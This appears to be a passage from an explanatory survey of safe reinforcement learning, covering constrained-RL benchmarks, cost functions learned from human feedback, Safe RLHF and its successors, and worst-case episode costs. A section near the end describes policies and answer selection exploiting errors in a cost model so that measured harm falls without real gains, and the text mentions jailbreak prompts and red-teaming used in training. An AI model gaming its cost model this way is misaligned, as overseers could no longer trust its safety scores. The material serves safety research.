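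A stricter limit makes this failure more likely. Tomilin and colleagues ran versions of their scenarios with a limit of zero, in which any violation ended the episode or erased most of the agent's progress. PPO-Lagrangian received almost no reward in five of the six scenarios. In the sixth, Precipice Plunge, it learned to go down the cave with hardly any falls and received five times as much reward as PPO, whose episodes ended after its first leap. Tomilin and colleagues think the penalties in the other scenarios discouraged the agent from exploring at all.

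Training an agent on easier levels first can improve its return. On the hardest level of Remedy Rush, an agent trained only on that level for 300 million steps had a return of 6.7 and a cost of 3.9. Another agent, trained for 100 million steps on each of the three levels, had a return of 18.8 and a cost of 4.9. Both costs were within the limit, so the first agent's low return came from poor learning rather than the safety constraint.

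Only the industrial tasks allow direct measurement of such losses. For the deterministic tasks, Ramanujam and colleagues used an optimisation solver to find the highest reward possible without breaking any constraint. They counted an environment as reasonably solved if an algorithm came within 35% of this optimum with a cost below 25. At least one algorithm did so in five of the eight test cases in their main comparison.

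The other three involved blending materials or assigning batches to equipment. In these problems, a tiny change to an action can make a whole schedule impossible, but most constrained algorithms rely on cost changing smoothly. TRPO-Lagrangian met the limit most often, but in only five of the eight cases.

### Which algorithms keep to the limit

Speed limits are much easier to meet than limits on collisions. Ji and colleagues compared eight constrained algorithms on six speed-limit tasks and 20 navigation tasks. They write that every algorithm kept to the limit on the speed tasks, but in their table of results, four of the 48 combinations of algorithm and task exceeded it, the worst with a cost 2.4 times the limit. On the navigation tasks, the algorithms exceeded the limit in more than half of the 160 combinations.

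CPO met the cost limit on all six speed tasks but on only eight of the 20 navigation tasks, while PPO-Lagrangian met it on five speed tasks and 14 navigation tasks. In OmniSafe's results, CPO similarly succeeded on every speed task but on no navigation task. CPO's good results in 2017 and bad ones in 2019 may therefore both be right for the tasks used.

Ji and colleagues attribute the swings in navigation results to randomness in the tasks. A navigating robot faces a new arrangement of hazards in every episode, whereas a running robot can learn one speed and keep to it. The navigating robot's cost also depends on events that may happen only a few times in an episode, which makes its average cost harder to estimate.

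Results can differ as much between implementations of the same algorithm as between different algorithms. Ji and colleagues compared their software with earlier versions. On a task where a humanoid robot must keep to a speed limit, their PPO-Lagrangian achieved 72% of unconstrained PPO's return, while an older version achieved 7%. Both stayed within the limit. On a button-pressing task, their version of FOCOPS had a relative return of 0.04 and a cost 1.2 times the limit, while the original version had a return of 0.53 and a cost six times the limit.

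Method rankings also change between suites. Tomilin and colleagues found that adding a PID controller to PPO-Lagrangian raised the return in all six Doom scenarios at the easiest level, and they consider this combination arguably the most effective method overall. It was among the weaker methods in a later suite from some of the same researchers.

### The 2026 comparison

That later suite is *CRAX*, which runs the physics and the training together on a graphics processor. It simulates 25 to 180 times as many steps per second as Safety-Gymnasium, so its full set of experiments takes two weeks on one processor instead of nearly a year. The suite has eight tasks:

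| Task | What the robot does | What counts as a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reaches a series of goals | Touching obstacles or entering hazard areas |
| Push | Pushes a block into goals | The same, for the robot but not the block |
| Circle | Circles a fixed point | Leaving the permitted area or entering hazards |
| Velocity | Runs forwards | Exceeding a speed limit |
| Height | Moves forwards under a low ceiling | Rising above a set height |
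| Pathway | Walks along a path | Stepping in hazards, or falling |
| Lift | Walks on some of its six legs | Touching the ground with the other feet |
| Reach | Moves an arm to a target | Passing any part of the arm over a hazard |

Each task has three levels. In Lift, for example, the robot has to keep two, three and then four feet off the ground. The experiments compared seven safe-learning methods with ordinary PPO, training each for 500 million steps with ten random seeds and a cost limit of 25 per episode. Episodes lasted from 200 steps in Reach to 2,000 in Push, so the limit allowed an average cost per step of 0.125 in Reach but only 0.0125 in Push.

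The results cover 24 combinations of task and level. The second column below counts those in which a method had the highest return of any method within the limit:

| Method | Best return within the limit | Share of cases within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 2 of 24 | 12% |
| PPO with costs subtracted from reward | 1 of 24 | 50% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 of 24 | 96% |
| PPO with PID control | 1 of 24 | 79% |
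| PPO with Sauté's cost allowance | 1 of 24 | 25% |
| P3O | 8 of 24 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | 6 of 24 | 83% |
| CRPO | 3 of 24 | 58% |

PPO-Lagrangian was by far the most reliable at meeting the cost limit. It exceeded the limit only once, with an average cost of 25.3 on the easiest level of Circle. But it rarely had the highest return. P3O had a higher return than PPO-Lagrangian in 14 of the 17 cases where P3O was feasible, while FOCOPS did so in only eight of its 20 feasible cases.

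The counts treat every case alike, although some are much more informative than others. Four examples show why:

| Task and level | PPO, no limit: return and cost | PPO-Lagrangian: return and cost | P3O: return and cost | FOCOPS: return and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, level 1 | 36.6 at 100.4 | 34.3 at 24.9 | 33.6 at 25.2 | 37.2 at 25.1 |
| Goal, level 3 | 25.7 at 192.7 | 7.0 at 18.8 | 56.0 at 23.5 | 63.6 at 26.6 |
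| Lift, level 3 | 15.6 at 135.9 | 0.0 at 1.4 | 0.1 at 1.4 | 0.0 at 1.3 |
| Height, level 1 | 5,230 at 20.2 | 2,793 at 6.4 | 2,329 at 6.9 | 2,564 at 6.4 |

PPO-Lagrangian won the first case because FOCOPS, which had a higher return, was 0.1 over the limit. P3O won the third with a return of 0.1, so it made almost no progress on the task, though slightly more than its rivals.

In the fourth case, PPO met the limit even though its training doesn't take the limit into account. All seven safe-learning methods earned less reward than PPO, and the limit can't be the reason, since PPO's policy met it. PPO also met the limit on the first two levels of Pathway, so three of the 24 cases provide little evidence about a method's ability to respect a limit.

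Goal at level 3 has the opposite problem, because P3O and FOCOPS earned more than twice PPO's return at a fraction of the cost. A cost limit can never raise the best possible return, so PPO must have been far from the best policy. In Safety-Gymnasium, a constrained algorithm earned 5.3 times PPO's return on a pushing task while staying within the limit. Scores relative to PPO, including those from Safety Gym, are therefore a poor guide to how much return an agent must give up to be safe.

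### Costs during training and at other limits

The final cost totals also leave out the costs incurred during training. *CRAX* compared four methods on the easiest level of each task and measured how far their costs exceeded the limit during training. P3O overshot the most on every task where any method exceeded the limit, except Circle. On Velocity, its cost exceeded the limit by more than 25 on average over the whole of training, although its final policy was within the limit. The PID version of PPO-Lagrangian overshot less than the ordinary version on every task where either exceeded the limit.

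P3O also learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of the eight tasks. Faster learning may justify more violations in a simulator, but the slower methods would look much better if each violation were a collision with a real person.

Further experiments trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35. It adapted to all three, but its return fell much more when the limit dropped from 25 to 15 than it rose when the limit increased from 25 to 35. This fits the theory of zero duality gap, which implies that lowering the limit reduces return by at least as much as raising the limit by the same amount increases it. Results at one limit may still not predict which method is better at another, as the reversals found by Spoor and colleagues suggest.

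### How many runs are enough

Two training runs of the same algorithm can produce very different results because of random starting parameters and random events in the environment. To measure this, *CRAX* trained every method with 20 seeds on the easiest level of each of the eight tasks. It then calculated a 95% confidence interval for the average result and expressed half the interval's width as a percentage of that average.

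With two seeds, this figure was about 90%, so an average return of 10 would have an interval from 1 to 19. It fell to 40% with three seeds and 22% with five, and seeds beyond five helped much less. With ten seeds, it was about 5% on Goal and Circle but near 30% on Push, Lift and Pathway.

Running only a few seeds can also make results look more certain than they are. On Push and Reach, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree.

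Safety Gym's results came from three seeds per environment. The 40% figure doesn't apply directly to other tasks and algorithms, and averaging over 18 environments removes some of the noise. The large difference between CPO and the Lagrangian methods is probably real, especially since later tests also found it. Claims that one method is 10% better than another on a single task are much weaker when they are based on three runs.

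### A general setting that changes the ranking

Extra seeds don't fix a comparison that handicaps some of the methods. PPO's *clip* setting, which is unrelated to costs, removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a certain proportion in one update. The main experiments in *CRAX* set it to 0.3, a value taken from software tuned for robots without cost limits. FOCOPS doesn't use this setting.

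A separate set of experiments varied it, with three seeds and 300 million steps. The returns on the easiest level of three tasks were:

| Task | FOCOPS | PPO-Lagrangian, clip 0.3 | PPO-Lagrangian, clip 0.1 | P3O, clip 0.3 | P3O, clip 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 36.8 | 33.9 | 37.2 | 34.3 | 37.4 |
| Push | 50.3 | 25.3 | 81.2 | 34.0 | 82.1 |
| Reach | 112.9 | 38.0 | 108.7 | 28.9 | 116.4 |

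On Push, the smaller clip more than tripled PPO-Lagrangian's return, to 81.2, and kept its average cost just below 25. FOCOPS did best on Push in the main comparison with a return of only 64.3, seemingly in large part because the other algorithms used a poor setting. The differences on Goal are too small to mean much with three seeds.

Safety-specific settings mattered less for most methods. For instance, PPO-Lagrangian's return on Push ranged from 24 to 39 depending on how quickly it raised its multiplier. Costs stayed close to the limit under most settings of PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version and FOCOPS. The finding that these methods can usually meet an average limit is therefore more robust than any ranking of their returns.

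### Learning from images

In most of these experiments, the agent receives exact readings of its own movements and of nearby objects. *CRAX* also trained four algorithms (PPO, PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and FOCOPS) on small camera images, taken either from the robot's viewpoint or from outside. None of the four learned a meaningful policy on five of the eight tasks, so those results don't show whether the algorithms can make useful behaviour safe.

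On Goal, Push and Circle, every method earned less reward with the robot's own camera than with exact readings, and even less with the outside camera. No method learned to push the block using the outside camera. The cost limit also became harder to meet, since a robot can't reliably avoid a hazard if it can't judge where the hazard is.

Agents in the Doom scenarios did learn from images, but they had simpler controls, and poor perception still limited their performance. When Tomilin and colleagues gave agents images that coloured each type of object differently, the return in a weapon-collecting scenario rose by 21% at a similar cost. Giving PPO exact distances raised its return in the cave scenario by 34%.

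SafeDreamer, which uses a world model, kept costs near zero on camera-based navigation, so learning from images doesn't rule out low costs. The four common algorithms in the *CRAX* experiments struggled with images, but the experiments didn't include any method with a world model, so we don't know how one would do on the same tasks.

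## Whether a cost function can be learned from human judgements

The simulators in these benchmarks can calculate every cost exactly because their code contains the rule for it. Many real tasks have no such rule. A passenger can tell that a lane change was too aggressive, and a reader can tell that an answer would help a poisoner, though neither could easily write the rule. Ray and colleagues responded to the specification problem by saying that an algorithm could learn the cost function from judgements like these.

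### Inferring a cost from labelled episodes

In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) assume that the designer knows the reward function and the cost limit but not the cost function. Between rounds of training, an evaluator watches some of the agent's episodes. The algorithm divides each episode into segments, and the evaluator marks a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happened in it. The algorithm must then infer which steps made the segment unsafe.

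A segment is safe only if all its steps are, so the natural estimate of its safety is the product of the probabilities that each step is safe. For long segments this product is almost zero, which makes training unstable. Chirra and colleagues instead give every step the label of its segment and train an ordinary classifier on the steps. If action $a$ in state $s$ appears $n_{\text{safe}}$ times in safe segments and $n_{\text{unsafe}}$ times in unsafe ones, the best estimate of its probability of being safe is

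$$p(s,a) = \frac{n_{\text{safe}}}{n_{\text{safe}} + n_{\text{unsafe}}}$$

The inferred cost is 1 if $p$ is below one half and 0 otherwise.

If the evaluator makes no mistakes, an unsafe step never appears in a safe segment, so its inferred cost is always 1. But a safe step can also get a cost of 1 if it appears mostly in unsafe segments. Suppose the courier robot goes through the square on five of every eight trips, and the evaluator labels whole trips. The depot gate then appears in five unsafe trips for every three safe ones, so its estimated probability of being safe is 0.375, and the robot incurs a cost for leaving the depot. More safe trips or shorter segments would correct this, though shorter segments would mean more work for the evaluator.

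Because all the errors go in this direction, the inferred cost of a policy is never below its true cost. Chirra and colleagues conclude that if a policy's inferred cost is within the limit, its true cost is too. This guarantee requires correct labels, feedback on every state and an ideal classifier. Overestimated costs also make the agent too cautious. On one task where this was a particular problem, raising the cost limit improved performance, but the designer has to guess how far to raise it, and the guarantee no longer holds if the increase is larger than the overestimate.

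The tests compared agents trained on inferred costs with PPO-Lagrangian agents trained on the true cost function. These four tasks were the hardest:

| Task and cost limit | True cost function, best run: return and cost | Inferred cost, average of six runs: return and cost |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal, 40 | 26.2 at 34.2 | 24.7 at 35.1 |
| CarGoal, 40 | 27.4 at 41.7 | 24.3 at 41.3 |
| PointPush, 35 | 6.0 at 26.1 | 2.7 at 30.5 |
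| CarPush, 35 | 3.1 at 20.5 | 1.5 at 27.7 |

The inferred costs worked nearly as well as the true ones on the Goal tasks but less well on the Push tasks. This comparison puts the new method at a disadvantage, because it sets the method's average result against the best run with the true costs. All four tasks needed a label for every step, because the robot touches small obstacles only briefly. The method's main advantage, feedback on long segments, therefore helped only on easier tasks.

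More importantly, a script generated the labels from the true cost function, without human evaluators, so the experiments show that the algorithm can recover a cost function that already exists. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback is often noisy and recommend trying the method with real evaluators. If an evaluator overlooks a near miss, the classifier may learn that an unsafe step is safe, which can make the inferred cost too low.

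### Demonstrations and transfer

*Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* infers the rules from the behaviour of an expert who already follows them. If an expert courier always takes the service road, even though crossing the square would earn more, some rule presumably forbids crossing it. The method needs suitable experts, and Chirra and colleagues point out that these are hard to find when, for example, a robot's body differs from a person's.

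Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, used both good and bad demonstrations. Their agent had to cross a grid of five by five cells, one of which was dangerous. Partway through training they added a second dangerous cell and supplied new demonstrations. The table gives the average number of violations per episode:

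| Agent | One dangerous cell | Two dangerous cells |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1.76 | 2.59 |
| Learned constraint | 0.83 | 1.52 |
| Handwritten constraint | 1.10 | 1.86 |

The learned constraint did at least as well as the handwritten one, but the difference was smaller than the variation between the ten trials. All of these agents did poorly, reaching the goal safely in only 16% to 23% of episodes. Chua and colleagues also trained a small language model on the same grid. With the learned constraint, it had no violations but succeeded only 20% of the time. With the handwritten constraint, it succeeded 90% of the time and had very few violations.

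Ray and colleagues conjectured that a cost function could carry over from one task to another. Chirra and colleagues tested something close to this by learning a cost function while training the simple Point robot, then using it to train the four-legged Doggo without new labels. To allow the transfer, they left the robot's movements out of the data and kept only its readings of nearby objects. On the Goal task, Doggo had a return of 1.20 and a cost of 37.3 with the transferred function, compared with 1.45 and 40.9 with the true cost function.

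So a learned detector can work for a different machine, at least if both sense hazards in the same way. The evidence is limited to three seeds, and Doggo did little of the Goal task under either cost function. Neither this study nor the grid experiment, which changed only the hazards, tests the conjecture, because both kept the task the same.

### How Safe RLHF learns a cost

Developers commonly train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they prefer, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A single preference combines judgements of how helpful and how harmless each answer is. For example, someone who compares a detailed answer to "How to become a serial killer" with a refusal has to decide whether helpfulness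 or harmlessness matters more.

In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), paid labellers first marked each answer as safe or harmful. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The labellers then ranked pairs of answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

The reward model $R$ learns from the helpfulness rankings. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y_w$ the more helpful answer and $y_l$ the other one, and let $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a probability. The training loss is

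$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

For the cost model $C$, $y_w$ is the more harmful answer. Each answer also has a sign $s$, which is $+1$ if the labellers marked it harmful and $-1$ if they marked it safe:

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(C(x,y_w) - C(x,y_l)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_w C(x,y_w)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_l C(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

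The cost model learns from the rankings which answers are more harmful, and the remaining terms train it to give harmful answers positive costs and safe ones negative costs. For example, if two answers have costs of 2 and −1, the model predicts a 95% probability that people will rank the first as more harmful and an 88% probability that they will mark the first as harmful.

Each answer is in effect an episode with a single reward and a single cost. Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less, but this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average:

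$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] \le d$$

During training, the language model answers a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score the answers. PPO then updates the language model to increase reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. As in other Lagrangian methods, $\lambda$ rises or falls with the average cost. Since costs can be negative, very cautious answers can offset harmful ones in the average. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2025) call this problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*.

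### What Safe RLHF achieved

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a small open model from 2023, and trained it in three rounds. In each round they collected new answers and labels, trained new reward and cost models, and ran the training loop. From the second round on, researchers also red-teamed the model, attacking it with prompts designed to produce harmful answers, and added the successful prompts to the data.

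On a set of test prompts, the share of answers that the labellers marked harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human comparisons with the original, the model's Elo rating, a score calculated from wins and losses, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. Gaps of that size correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons.

All seven fixed penalties tested, ranging from 0.01 to 100, did less well than Safe RLHF when judged by GPT-4. The highest and lowest penalties favoured one goal at the expense of the other, while penalties of 1 and 2 balanced them better. This supports setting a limit instead of a fixed penalty, although an untested penalty might have come closer to Safe RLHF.

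Ray and colleagues' other conjecture was that "do"s and "don't"s are easier to learn separately. Labellers agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. A model trained on those overall preferences became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF. These results are direct evidence for the conjecture in one setting, though the improvement in agreement is modest.

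Critics can object that somebody still had to decide what counts as harm when drawing up the list of 14 categories, even though nobody had to write a formula that converts text into a cost. A labeller who follows the guide will mark an answer safe if its harm isn't on the list.

### How well cost models agree with people

Dai and colleagues' first-round cost model correctly classified 95.6% of test answers as safe or harmful. The second and third models scored 84.5% and 85.9%, but their rounds included red-teaming, so the drop may reflect harder prompts. All three ranked between 74% and 76% of answer pairs correctly, and it would be hard to do much better when the labellers agree with each other only two-thirds of the time.

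A cost model with an accuracy of about 86% is more useful for training than for checking the result. Suppose the model is equally accurate on safe and harmful answers, and 2.45% of 1,000 answers are harmful. It would flag about 21 of the 24 or 25 harmful answers, along with about 138 safe ones. Nearly nine in ten flagged answers would be safe, and the model's estimate of the harmful share would be 16%. Dai and colleagues' figure of 2.45% is more credible because people judged the answers.

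Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the rankings themselves cause errors. When labellers compare two harmless answers, the loss still raises the cost of the slightly worse one. A prompt with $k$ answers has $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ labels. Pandit and colleagues construct an example with five answers, and so ten comparisons and five labels, in which a safe answer ends up with a positive cost.

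They also found that the Safe RLHF cost model reacted to alarming words. In one case, a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock, and the answer was that the character couldn't do it without a lockpick and should call a locksmith or wait. The cost model scored this harmless reply at 0.80, which counts as harmful.

Their replacement is a plain classifier, a language model trained on 2,500 prompts and answers that people had marked safe or unsafe. It gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. They used both cost models to score answers to 1,000 prompts, and human experts checked the answers each model had called safe:

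| Source of the answers | Cost model | Answers it called safe | Confirmed by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 |
| Safe RLHF | Classifier | 786 | 714 |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 230 | 217 |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Classifier | 898 | 842 |

The experts agreed with more than 90% of the older cost model's "safe" labels, much as they did with the classifier's. But the cost model wrongly flagged at least 628 safe answers from Safe RLHF's own language model, far more than its accuracy on Dai and colleagues' data would suggest. The new prompts probably explain part of the difference, because Pandit and colleagues' collection includes role-play, indirect requests and *jailbreaks* (prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's training).

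The same pattern appeared on XSTest, an outside test with 450 prompts that checks whether models can tell harmless requests containing alarming words from harmful ones. The older cost model scored 0.07 on Safe RLHF's answers and 0.32 on the new model's. On the same two sets of answers, the classifier scored 0.91 and 0.96, and human reviewers scored 0.89 and 0.92.

Pandit and colleagues conclude that cost models should learn from safety labels alone. But Dai and colleagues had used a safety classifier's output as the cost, and it reduced harm much less than their cost model, which learned from both labels and rankings. Pandit and colleagues changed the training examples, the cost model and the penalty together, so their results don't show how much dropping the rankings helped.

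### A fixed penalty and its certificate

The word "certifiable" refers to the penalty. Pandit and colleagues use a fixed weight $\lambda$ rather than an adjustable multiplier. They subtract $\lambda$ times any amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit, much as P3O does. They prove that if $\lambda$ is at least the maximum reward divided by $\epsilon$, the best policy under this penalty exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$. For example, if rewards range from 0 to 10, a $\lambda$ of 200 keeps the excess to at most 0.05.

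In practice, they chose a moderate $\lambda$ by experiment and didn't use the maximum reward, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the models they trained. The guarantee also applies only to the average cost, so a model that met the theorem's conditions could still give some harmful answers.

On 120 new jailbreak prompts, Certifiable Safe RLHF gave 14 unsafe answers and Safe RLHF gave 98. The classifier that judged these answers had also supplied the cost during Certifiable Safe RLHF's training. Human judges saw a smaller difference. Over 1,172 prompts, some of them jailbreaks, Certifiable Safe RLHF's win rate against Safe RLHF was 59% for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness, with ties counted as half a win.

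### A safety test on new answers

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address the uncertainty in the average cost. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside before training. It then trains the language model under a pessimistic limit, which applies to the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation. Finally, it scores answers to the unused prompts and calculates an upper bound on the true average:

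$$U = \bar{C} + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{S}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $\bar{C}$ and $S$ are the average and standard deviation of the costs of $m$ answers, $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of error, and $t$ comes from Student's $t$-distribution. If $U$ is above the limit, the method returns no model.

Suppose the limit is zero, $\delta$ is 0.1, and the answers have an average cost of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 3. With 400 answers, $U$ is about −0.11 and the model passes. With 100 answers, $U$ is about 0.09 and it fails, even though the average is the same.

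In 30 trials, Chittepu and colleagues never obtained a model that exceeded the limit. If the trials were independent, this would give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 10%, the rate they aimed to guarantee. They also compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF at a limit of zero and at four stricter limits. HC-RLHF met all five and Safe RLHF met three, but each method was run only once per limit. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's answer as more harmless for 46, Safe RLHF's for 29, and neither for 25.

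The guarantee assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues warn that harmful prompts may become more common, or that people may rephrase them to avoid detection. The guarantee also covers only the cost model's scores, so a larger test reduces the uncertainty about the average score but doesn't correct the cost model's errors in judging answers.

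They also trained their cost model on harmfulness rankings alone, without the terms that Dai and colleagues used to fix the sign. The ranking loss depends only on differences between costs, so adding 5 to every cost would leave it unchanged. Nothing in the training data therefore makes zero the boundary between safe and harmful, yet the main safety test checks whether the average cost is below zero.

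### Training without a cost model

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, remove the separate models altogether. Their method builds on *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, which trains the language model on ranked pairs without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the model before this training, $\pi$ the model as it changes, and $\beta$ a fixed constant. The quantity

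$$u = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}{\pi(y_l|x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}$$

measures how far training has shifted the odds towards the preferred answer, $y_w$. DPO minimises $-\log\sigma(u)$, which rewards a larger shift.

SafeDPO changes the pairs and the loss. If the more helpful answer is harmful and the other is safe, the method swaps them, so that the safe answer becomes the preferred one. It then minimises

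$$-\log\sigma\big(u - m\,(h_l - h_w)\big)$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a safe one, and $m$ is a *safety margin*. The margin has an effect only when the two labels differ. With $u = 1$ and $m = 2$, for instance, the loss for a safe answer paired with a harmful one is 1.31 instead of 0.31, so training keeps pushing the odds towards the safe answer.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, show that this loss follows from subtracting a penalty of $m$ from the reward of every harmful answer. As $m$ grows without limit, the best language model stops giving harmful answers. The target of SafeDPO is therefore the strict requirement that Dai and colleagues replaced with an average. A very large $m$ makes training numerically unstable, but swapping the answers has much the same effect on their order, so a moderate margin is enough.

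Papernotes' *SafeDPO*, an online summary, reports that 96.87% of the method's answers on a standard dataset were harmless and that training was 25 times as fast as with Safe RLHF. The method has no cost model that training could exploit, but the designer still needs another way to measure harm in the finished model. Errors in the safety labels also affect the language model directly.

### Applying the penalty when the model answers

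*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the penalty when the model answers. In the simplest version of the method, LARA, the model generates several answers to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest $R - \lambda C$, which is a form of *best-of-N* sampling.

Suppose a prompt has three candidate answers:

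| Answer | Reward | Cost | Score, $\lambda = 0$ | Score, $\lambda = 0.6$ | Score, $\lambda = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed but dangerous | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2.6 | −3 |
| Useful and safe | 3 | −1 | 3 | 3.6 | 5 |
| Refusal | 1 | −3 | 1 | 2.8 | 7 |

With no penalty the system returns the dangerous answer, and with a penalty of 2 it refuses. LARA finds a value in between by calibrating $\lambda$ once on a small set of prompts. It uses the fact that, for a given $\lambda$, the ideal distribution of answers is

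$$\pi_\lambda(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\left(\frac{R(x,y) - \lambda C(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The average cost under this distribution never rises as $\lambda$ increases, so a simple search finds the smallest $\lambda$ that meets the limit. If the limit changes, the designer can recalibrate $\lambda$ without retraining the language model.

In tests with two small language models, lower values of $\lambda$ broke the limit and higher ones made the answers less helpful than necessary. Among the methods that leave the model unchanged, LARA with best-of-N had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. It was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless, as measured by the reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project. Safe RLHF is more complex than these methods, but it had the best overall balance on this test.

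### When a system optimises against the cost model

Choosing the lowest of several cost estimates favours underestimates, as it did with the critic networks that Gao and colleagues studied. The bias grows with the number of answers compared. Suppose 16 answers are equally harmful, and the cost model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The lowest estimate will be about 1.8 below the true cost on average. With 100 answers, the gap is about 2.5. The average estimate for the chosen answers could then meet the limit even though the answers are no safer.

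Reinforcement learning creates the same pressure, because it makes answers more likely when the cost model scores them too low. Methods such as HC-RLHF limit this by penalising the language model for moving too far from its starting point. Dai and colleagues also trained new cost models in each round on the language model's latest answers, which gave people a chance to correct such errors.

LARA's results may show this problem. Helpfulness and harmlessness scores from the Safe RLHF models changed clearly as $\lambda$ increased under best-of-N. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of answers to the same 1,024 prompts were almost the same for $\lambda$ values of 0, 0.6 (the calibrated value) and 2. Either the penalty mainly selected answers that the cost model scored favourably, or GPT-4o-mini failed to detect a real improvement.

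Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues prefer the second explanation. The GPT judge's ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Safe RLHF models, which suggests that the judge was mostly rating overall quality. But the same judge gave higher harmlessness ratings as $\lambda$ increased under three other methods, which apply the penalty word by word, so its ratings did reflect the penalty in some cases. Human ratings of the best-of-N answers could settle the question, but the evaluation used only models.

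## Whether a policy within its average limit is safe in its worst episodes

A policy can meet a limit on average cost even if the cost of some episodes is far above that limit. Recent experiments measure how much the costs of trained policies vary between episodes.

### The worst tenth of episodes

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Samuel Tetteh and Cody Fleming tested the final policies of five standard algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, all with a cost limit of 25. They ran each policy for 100 episodes, each with a new layout, and averaged the ten highest episode costs to estimate the CVaR of the worst 10%. They call a policy *tail-safe* if that average is also 25 or less. SAC-Lagrangian in the table combines a Lagrange multiplier with SAC, an algorithm that learns from stored experience.

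| Task | Algorithm | Return | Average cost | Average cost of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
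| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

None of the nine results is tail-safe, but only CPO's has an average within the limit. The other eight exceed the limit on average too, so the usual measure would have been enough to identify them as unsafe. Short training probably explains part of the excess. Tetteh and Fleming trained for a million steps, whereas Spoor and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian for 35 million on PointGoal1 and got an average cost of 25.5.

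A later test on the PointPush1 task produced two clearer examples. SAC-Lagrangian had an average cost of 8 across all episodes and 76 across the worst tenth. For OQ-SAC, an algorithm that Tetteh and Fleming adapted from McCarthy and colleagues' work on cautious agents, the averages were 20 and 204. When costs can't be negative, the average across the worst tenth can be at most ten times the overall average. Both results are close to that maximum, so nearly all the cost came from the worst tenth of episodes. Both agents also had a return of about zero, so they incurred these costs without doing the task.

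The factor of ten also means that any policy with a true average cost of 2.5 or less is tail-safe at a limit of 25.

### Where stricter limits work

Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stricter constraint on PointGoal1 and PointButton1, in 38 training runs. The first let the agent pursue reward only in states from which a network predicted that the agent could stay safe. The second added the remaining cost allowance to the agent's state, as in *Sauté RL*. The third made the Lagrange multiplier respond to high costs among the last ten episodes. The fourth used a critic that predicted the whole range of future costs for each action.

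None of them helped. As the penalties grew, the return fell towards zero, yet the worst tenth of episodes on PointGoal1 still had an average cost above about 130. One plausible reason is that a robot with little incentive to move can drift into a hazard area and stay there, incurring cost on every step. The cost curves fit this explanation, since the worst navigation episodes accumulated cost over long stretches, but the experiments didn't test it.

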